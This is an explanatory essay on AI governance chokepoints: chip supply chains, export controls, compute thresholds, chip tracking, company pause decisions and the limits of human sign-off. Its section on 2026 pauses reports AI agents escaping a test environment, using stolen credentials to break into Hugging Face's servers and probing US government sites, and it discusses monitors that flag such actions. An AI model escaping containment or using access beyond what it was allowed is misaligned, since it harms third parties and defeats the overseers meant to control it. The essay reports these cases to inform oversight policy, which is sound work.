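A new designer also has to supply software that lets customers run their models on the chip. Huawei released its version in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Nvidia has improved its software over years by fixing faults that demanding customers ran into, and a competitor can't gain that experience from documentation.

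The next step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print the circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML began developing them in the late 1990s, and chipmakers first used them for mass production in 2019. Engineers learn through practice how to align these machines, keep them clean and trace their faults. By 2025 a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China's efforts to succeed until after 2030.

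Without EUV, a factory can print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre this way. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in its factories, and one speck of dust can ruin a chip. If defects fall at random, with $D$ of them per square centimetre, the share of chips of area $A$ that have none is

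$$\text{yield}=e^{-DA}$$

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of chips measuring 6.65 square centimetres will work, compared with 45% of chips measuring 4 square centimetres. Huawei reduced the chip size of its processors by roughly this much as it came to rely more on SMIC, and Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, the share of chips that work.

Engineers raise yield, the share of chips that work, by finding out which of the hundreds of manufacturing steps cause defects, and much of what they know isn't written down. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and started mass production there in late 2024, after delays that it blamed partly on a shortage of skilled workers. It brought in technicians from Taiwan. TSMC already knew the process it was using, so a newcomer would need longer.

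A processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Packaging then joins the memory and the processor on a piece of silicon with very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two processors and eight stacks of memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and HBM, rather than the processors themselves, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

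The times in this table are rough estimates for a newcomer with plenty of money but no access to the existing suppliers' staff.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time for a newcomer | What people learn mostly by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 2–4 years, longer for software | Getting full speed out of the chip |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 10–20 years | Aligning and maintaining the machine |
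| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | 5–10 years | Finding the causes of defects |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 5 years or more | Stacking thin chips without damage |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few contractors | 3–5 years | Joining large parts that warp as they heat |
| Data centre | Many | 1–3 years | Keeping thousands of chips working together |

### From chips to a data centre

Other companies build the finished chips into servers and racks. Even this step is difficult, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had manufacturing problems with racks of just 72 Blackwell chips. The racks then need a building, cooling, network cables and a lot of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use.

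Electricians, pipefitters and crane operators do much of the construction of a data centre. Once it is running, technicians replace failed parts and keep the cooling and power working. A developer can usually find another builder or electricity supplier, though it may have to wait years for a grid connection.

Building a data centre is the easiest step for a newcomer. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its first large data centre, Colossus 1, running in about four months by using an empty factory. Since then, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

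### What AI and robots do already

AI has taken over more of the work in chip design than in manufacturing or running data centres. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange the components of several generations of its chips, and engineers use language models to write and check the code that describes circuits. In advanced chip factories, robots have long carried wafers between machines, and software has scheduled the work and looked for defects. People still install and repair the machines and decide what to change when yield drops. In data centres, software adjusts the cooling and finds failing chips, but a technician usually has to replace them.

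AI shortens physical lead times less than office work because it can't speed up most of the steps involved. Suppose a new factory takes four years: one for design and paperwork, and three for construction, deliveries and trial production. If AI makes the design and paperwork 10 times faster, the factory takes 3.1 years, which is about 1.3 times faster overall. The same speedup in desk work would make a software project that is 90% desk work about 5.3 times faster.

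Trial production is slow because engineers have to wait for finished wafers to see whether a change has worked. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and having a finished AI chip. Engineers can try many changes at once, but if each round took five months, they could fit only 12 rounds into five years. AI could help them choose better changes or replace some trials with simulations. Robots could eventually do more of the construction, but they would have to be built first.

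However, companies that already make chips can expand quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the most powerful systems also grew 2.5-fold a year before 2025, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Developers are paying for this growth. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

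So slow construction limits newcomers much more than it limits established companies and their customers. That helps a government that wants to keep others from catching up, but it doesn't slow the leading developers.

### Is this the most durable chokepoint?

Chips are arguably the most durable chokepoint, because a developer can't copy them or quickly build an EUV machine. China has tried for years to build one and has not succeeded, even with its money and engineers. By contrast, a developer can keep a copy of its training text, replace human raters with AI, and hire its own experts and test writers.

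Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei support the claim until about 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

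Some steps will remain chokepoints longer than others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can give Huawei in 2026, but expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, partly because Huawei's suppliers can't get EUV lithography machines. So the memory chokepoint is already weakening, while the lithography chokepoint probably has at least several years left.

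These forecasts assume that the controls stay in place. They also don't include the possibility that AI greatly speeds up chip engineering in China. This would matter most in lithography, where the remaining problems are largely scientific.

How long chips remain a useful control point also depends on what the control is for. They can remain a chokepoint for the largest training runs, and for running very large numbers of AI agents, long after they have stopped being one for systems with today's capabilities. A shortage of compute would slow AI research less if labour could easily replace compute, but nobody has measured well how easily it can.

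### How control works

Under an export licence system, the seller tells the government what it wants to sell and to whom, and the government approves, refuses or sets conditions. The US Commerce Department mainly uses a chip's performance to decide whether it needs a licence. American technology goes into the design of nearly all advanced AI chips, so American rules can also cover chips made in Taiwan.

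The department has changed the rules repeatedly. It introduced broad chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July. It now considers sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to China case by case. The H200 has nine times the processing power that the control thresholds allow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

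Applicants must certify that sales to Chinese buyers won't reduce the supply of chips for customers in the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that the rule gives no method for determining this. The condition protects American buyers but provides no information about what the Chinese buyer will build.

Congress is now trying to write part of the policy into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December.

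**Reporting large training runs.** Other rules apply to the developer and depend on how much compute it uses to train a model. A common estimate is

$$\text{operations}\approx 6\times\text{active parameters}\times\text{training tokens}$$

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens would take about $3\times10^{25}$ operations. That exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The model would, however, fall below the $10^{26}$ operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply.

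Compute is a practical trigger for oversight because a developer has to plan it before training starts, so a regulator could ask questions months before there is a model to test. But compute measures only the size of a training run, and a smaller run on dangerous data could produce a more harmful model.

**Registering data centres.** A government can also require owners to report large computing clusters. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters capable of $10^{20}$ operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and on training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

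Outsiders can gather some of the information a register would hold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company statements to estimate the size of a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Its estimate is 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a unit researchers often use to compare different chips. A register would give better figures, and could also name the person who has to let an inspector in.

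**Checking where chips are.** The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they have reached a forbidden destination. The draft allows inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

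One way to use signals relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes time $t$, the chip can't be farther away than

$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. For a server in Singapore, this would rule out mainland China. A slow reply proves nothing, since a busy network also causes delays, and a chip that is switched off can't reply at all. In both cases, someone would need to go and look.

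The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Inspections are simpler, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out a weakness in the March draft. It asks for "periodic" audits, which an owner may be able to prepare for, and doesn't require random ones. Random inspections need not be large. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. If an inspector picks 10 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips at once, the chance that all 10 are there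 is

$$\left(\frac{86{,}000}{136{,}000}\right)^{10}\approx 1\%$$

Missing chips don't prove smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. But he said Megaspeed didn't seem to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes, and that Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A supplier can therefore punish a customer who refuses an inspection, but only by withholding future chips.

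### The record up to December 2026

Export controls have left Chinese developers with much less compute than their American competitors. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Inner Mongolia site has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The controls don't explain the whole difference, because American companies also had more money to spend and China restricted imports of the H20 chip.

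China has filled part of the gap with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Then it estimated how many sellers operated in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The rough agreement between the two results gives the figure some support, but both methods rely partly on the same journalism, and Epoch AI's assumed detection rate ranges from 10% to 80%.

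Trade records can help detect chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

At the Senate hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added that Nvidia had complied with the law and that the supply chain was hard to track. Smuggled chips can cost up to twice the original price, so controls make compute more expensive even when some chips get past them.

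Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. US rules generally allow this if the customer is not on a sanctions list and the use is not forbidden. Of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, about 9 million were available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The share rented by Chinese customers is unknown, but even a tenth would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 660,000 smuggled.

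China's own production is growing but still depends on foreign parts.

| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Only about 240,000 of those 1.5 million Huawei chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted their sale to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. A control that buyers expect may therefore take two years to have its full effect.

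Huawei's chips are more useful for running models than for training them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's latest chips at a new data centre but does not currently plan to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch AI expects Huawei to make twice that many of these chips in 2026. The data centre may not start operating, even partially, until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

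### Months behind with a seventh of the compute

Chinese models trail by much less than Chinese chips do. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a reasonable guide to how far Chinese models trail. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on Epoch's general index. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months. It looks larger on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

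It may seem odd that a country with a seventh as much compute is only months behind. But when everything grows fast, a large gap in compute corresponds to a short gap in time. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, and that Chinese developers always have a seventh of the leaders' compute. They then reach the leaders' current level after

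$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln(5\times 3)}\approx 0.72\ \text{years, or about 9 months}$$

This agrees with the result from private benchmarks, though possibly by chance. National totals don't show how much compute the best developer in each country uses, and Chinese developers can also learn from the outputs of American models.

The formula suggests that the same controls would delay China longer if growth slowed. If training compute stopped growing and only algorithms improved, closing a sevenfold gap would take $\ln 7/\ln 3$, or about 1.8 years. A chip shortage also limits how many copies of a model a company can run, which benchmark scores don't measure. This limit could matter more as AI agents do more of the research.

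The export controls have therefore slowed Chinese developers without keeping any capability from them for long. A delay of several months could still be useful if somebody used it to prepare, for example by fixing security flaws before a model that can exploit them becomes available to everyone.

### What wears the control away

Chips keep working after a government stops selling them. A ban imposed today would not affect the millions already installed, and a rule that required location checks only on new chips would miss them too. Growth gradually solves this problem. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If it keeps growing at this rate, all of today's chips will make up only 15% of the total in two years:

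$$\frac{1}{2.6^2}\approx 15\%$$

More efficient algorithms are harder to deal with. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. Suppose the compute needed to reach Grok 4's capability falls threefold a year, the slowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, while the reporting threshold stays at $10^{26}$. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the table assumes a 90-day run at 40% of this rate.

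| Years later | Operations needed | H100s needed for 90 days | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0\times10^{26}$ | 161,000 | Yes |
| 1 | $1.7\times10^{26}$ | 54,000 | Yes |
| 2 | $5.6\times10^{25}$ | 18,000 | No |
| 3 | $1.9\times10^{25}$ | 6,000 | No |
| 4 | $6.2\times10^{24}$ | 2,000 | No |
| 5 | $2.1\times10^{24}$ | 660 | No |

The compute needed to train a model with this capability drops below the threshold after about 18 months. By the fifth year, a mid-sized company could train one without telling anyone. Newer chips would make this easier. If each year's chips are 1.6 times as fast as the last, about 63 of the latest chips could replace 660 H100s by then.

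Lowering the threshold threefold each year would keep this capability covered, but it would bring in many more developers, most of them training harmless models. If the threshold stays at $10^{26}$ operations while the largest runs grow fivefold a year, more and more runs will pass it, and the rule will cover models that are no longer unusual for their time. To cover only the leading developers, a regulator would have to raise the threshold regularly. A single threshold can't do this and also keep covering the same dangerous capability, so a regulator could use a rising compute threshold to find the leaders and separate tests of dangerous abilities for everyone else.

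Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. Normally the chips exchange updates after every step, which needs very fast connections. With newer methods, each site can take perhaps 500 steps before combining its results with the others. Training this way can be less efficient, and so far outside groups have used it mainly for models far smaller than frontier ones. But a rule applied to each building separately would already miss a run that uses several, so the rule should count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the chips are.

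Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs no training run and can adapt the model with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Running it still takes chips, so a limit on compute would restrict someone who wants to run a million agents far more than someone who needs ten. Such a limit is becoming less restrictive, because the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, much faster than their raw computing power.

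### From who can build to what they build

Chip controls determine who can build frontier models. They don't affect companies that can buy chips freely, including all the leading American developers. The controls would limit what those companies build only if someone could check how the companies use their chips.

Oversight through the chip supply chain is difficult because the companies best able to withhold chips are far up the chain from the people who use them. ASML could stop a whole country from building advanced chip factories, but it doesn't know what anyone trains on the finished chips. A cloud company knows who its customers are, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can cut off their access within minutes.

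Those records set an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. Under the table's assumptions, 10,000 H100s can perform about $3\times10^{25}$ operations in 90 days, so a customer who rented only those could not have completed a $10^{26}$-operation run in that time. The records don't show whether the customer was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated.

To find out, an inspector would need the developer's help. The developer could regularly save copies of the model during training and record the data and code used between one copy and the next. The inspector would choose a few of these stretches at random, repeat them on other chips and see whether the results matched. This would take little computing compared with the full run. But small calculation differences between chips would make an exact match unlikely, and the inspector would have to handle valuable secrets.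 The check would also miss any training that the developer left out of its records, unless the inspector could account for all the developer's chips.

In principle, an inspector could cover much of the world's AI compute by visiting a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mostly on Google and Amazon. But these suppliers would have to report customers who pay them a lot of money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also train their own models, so someone independent would have to check their records too.

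## Decisions to train, pause and release, and the staff who carry them out

Even a company with all the chips it wants needs someone's permission to use them. Company policy, a contract or the law requires a person to decide, although software could start a training run or publish a model by itself. People can withhold permission in minutes, but the requirement to ask for it can also disappear quickly, because a company's leaders can rewrite a safety policy in an afternoon. Building a rival to ASML's machines, by contrast, may take 20 years.

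### Who decides inside a company

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a new model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

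Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under an earlier version, described in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff wrote a report arguing that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether they had made the case. The company asked internal and external experts for feedback but gave them no vote.

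Most of the people who can overrule these executives are also insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Together, the founders and employees can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to protect the company's public mission.

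These people have strong financial reasons not to stop. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on compute. The company would probably have to keep paying for much of it during a pause. Mowshowitz's interpretation is that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

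### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic would reach its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to that. The company would also reach the threshold if AI doubled the pace of progress, so that models improved as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. This is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since progress also depends on compute.

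*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the rest of the test. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company needs only to "observe or expect" a doubling that meets these conditions.

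On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was only about that model.

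It makes sense to let expectations count, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has finished, and a company that waited for proof would decide too late. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

The weakness is that outsiders can't check what a company expects. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also kept its forecasts out of the public version of METR's assessment. Anthropic made the less convenient decision, so there is little reason to suspect it of hiding the truth. But another company could use the same freedom to decide that it expected no acceleration.

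Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Zinner lists what Anthropic plans to do instead, including ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic would also record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and by AI systems. If outsiders could read them, these records would supply much of the information that is missing when nobody writes decisions down. For now, Anthropic promises only reports on its progress and findings, with some external review.

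Anthropic lists more demanding measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers held back while others continued, they would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. That is plausible, since developers can't study models they don't have. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will be the first to adopt the measures.

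*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the latest version of Anthropic's policy, points out that the company has always been able to revise its commitments. Anthropic had also always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's pause is the best documented case of a leading developer stopping its own work. In July, a swarm of its agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for information they needed for a task.

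OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

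The second trigger came on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tested Astra, an upcoming model, and could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI allowed work on Astra only in its most secure research environments, and much of that work had to wait while engineers moved it there.

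OpenAI published figures on what happened to its chips. In the week after 7 August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline. If $A$ and $B$ are the amounts that Astra-class and other models had before, then

$$0.172\,B\approx 0.85\times0.592\,A,\qquad\text{so}\qquad B\approx 2.9\,A$$

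Astra-class models' share of the total therefore fell from about a quarter before the restriction to about a tenth afterwards, but the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers also told OpenAI they were finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

These figures cover one week, and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. Most of the Astra-class compute had gone to testing the new safety and security measures since 20 July, so the 59.2% isn't a cut from normal training. The figures also don't show what the other models gained from the extra compute.

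Even so, they suggest that stopping one project does little to slow a company that keeps its chips. Its researchers can work on other models, and some of what they learn will probably help the stopped project when it resumes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that this happened at a company that wanted its restriction to work. A company that resented the restriction could divert its compute more deliberately.

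The purpose of the August restriction was to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure place, and moving chips to less capable models is consistent with that. The restriction would have failed only if its purpose had been to slow AI progress as a whole.

In the July shutdown, by contrast, OpenAI closed the code-execution service that training runs used, whichever model they involved, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Restricting something that every project shares, such as a common service or the total amount of compute, would therefore be a better way to slow all of a company's research than restricting one model.

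Anthropic also paused some training, and OpenAI did so again in September.

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Possible critical cyber capabilities | Work on Astra outside the most secure environments | Until each type of work had moved |
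| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents, one in a test by AISI | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training of the most capable models | 11 days |

Press accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ on what triggered it and when it began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a configuration error that let a research model reach the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the start of the pause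 about five days earlier than Condon's account suggests. If the press can't establish when a pause began, a competitor deciding whether to pause as well can't be sure either.

None of these pauses lasted long. OpenAI began releasing Astra, as GPT-6 Astra, within about a month of restricting it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and also that companies' safety policies will become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

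### What outsiders can require

Most rules that now apply to American developers are voluntary or require only disclosure. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The government soon went further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied but published its objections, according to gonioai's *US government orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that companies now face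 a licensing system in practice.

This is the clearest case so far of an outside body stopping a frontier model, and the stop lasted 19 days. But it concerned access to finished models, so it came too late to affect how Anthropic trained them. It is also hard to judge whether the government uses this power well. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without knowing the criteria, developers can't design models to meet them, and the public can't tell whether a decision was made for safety or political reasons.

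The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary too. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards for the audits are set. A few days before the signing, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

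California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law makes a company's policy enforceable, but the company writes that policy and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Fines could run into millions of dollars, which is little to a company with tens of billions in revenue, but an investigation could matter more because the company would have to explain its decision.

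The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

| Rule | Status | Can an outsider refuse? |
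|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | Voluntary, but enforceable in California once published | No |
| June 2026 order on early access | Voluntary | No |
| Export controls, as used on 12 June | Binding | Yes, the Commerce Department can stop access |
| September Accord | Voluntary | No |
| SB 53 | Binding | No, but the state can seek fines afterwards |
| EU AI Act | Binding for models on the EU market | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model there |

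Neither of the bodies that can refuse has a routine right to approve a training run before it starts.

### When a signature means something

A rule that requires a person's approval is useful only if that person might say no. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, shows how easily approval becomes a formality. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

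| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

When the machine's suggestions were right, the three groups looked equally good. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced group then got more than half of the cases wrong. So a record of good decisions made by a person and a machine together doesn't prove that the person contributed anything.

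People also take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without an automated aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to report. Staff who depend on an AI monitor to flag an agent's dangerous actions could likewise miss the ones it doesn't flag.

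In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can provide oversight that the evidence suggests they mostly can't. Green argues that such a policy can be worse than none, because human approval makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its makers and users avoid blame. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they adopt a system.

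Unlike reading a scan, releasing a frontier model is a decision that comes up only a few times a year, and senior people can spend days on it. They are less likely to approve it by habit, but they depend on other people's reports. If AI agents run the tests and write the reports, automation bias can affect the decision even when the executives read every page carefully. At least one of their advisers should have examined some of the raw results.

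Whether work stops or continues by default also matters. When OpenAI's new monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". This rule is better than one that requires proof of danger, because it also stops activity that nobody understands. The teams still have to carry out the pause, according to OpenAI's own account, although Nolan describes it as automatic. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

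An auditor could test whether approval is real by looking at how often people refuse. Suppose 3% of requests to start a large job deserve refusal and a careful approver catches half of those. The chance of seeing no refusals in 200 requests would then be

$$(1-0.015)^{200}\approx 5\%$$

A record of 200 approvals and no refusals would be suspicious, unless teams had learned to drop bad requests before submitting them. An auditor could find out whether the approver catches bad requests by adding a few that ought to fail and counting how many are approved. For rare decisions such as releases, the auditor would have to look at individual cases and ask what evidence would have changed the approver's mind.

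### Staff who can refuse, leave or report

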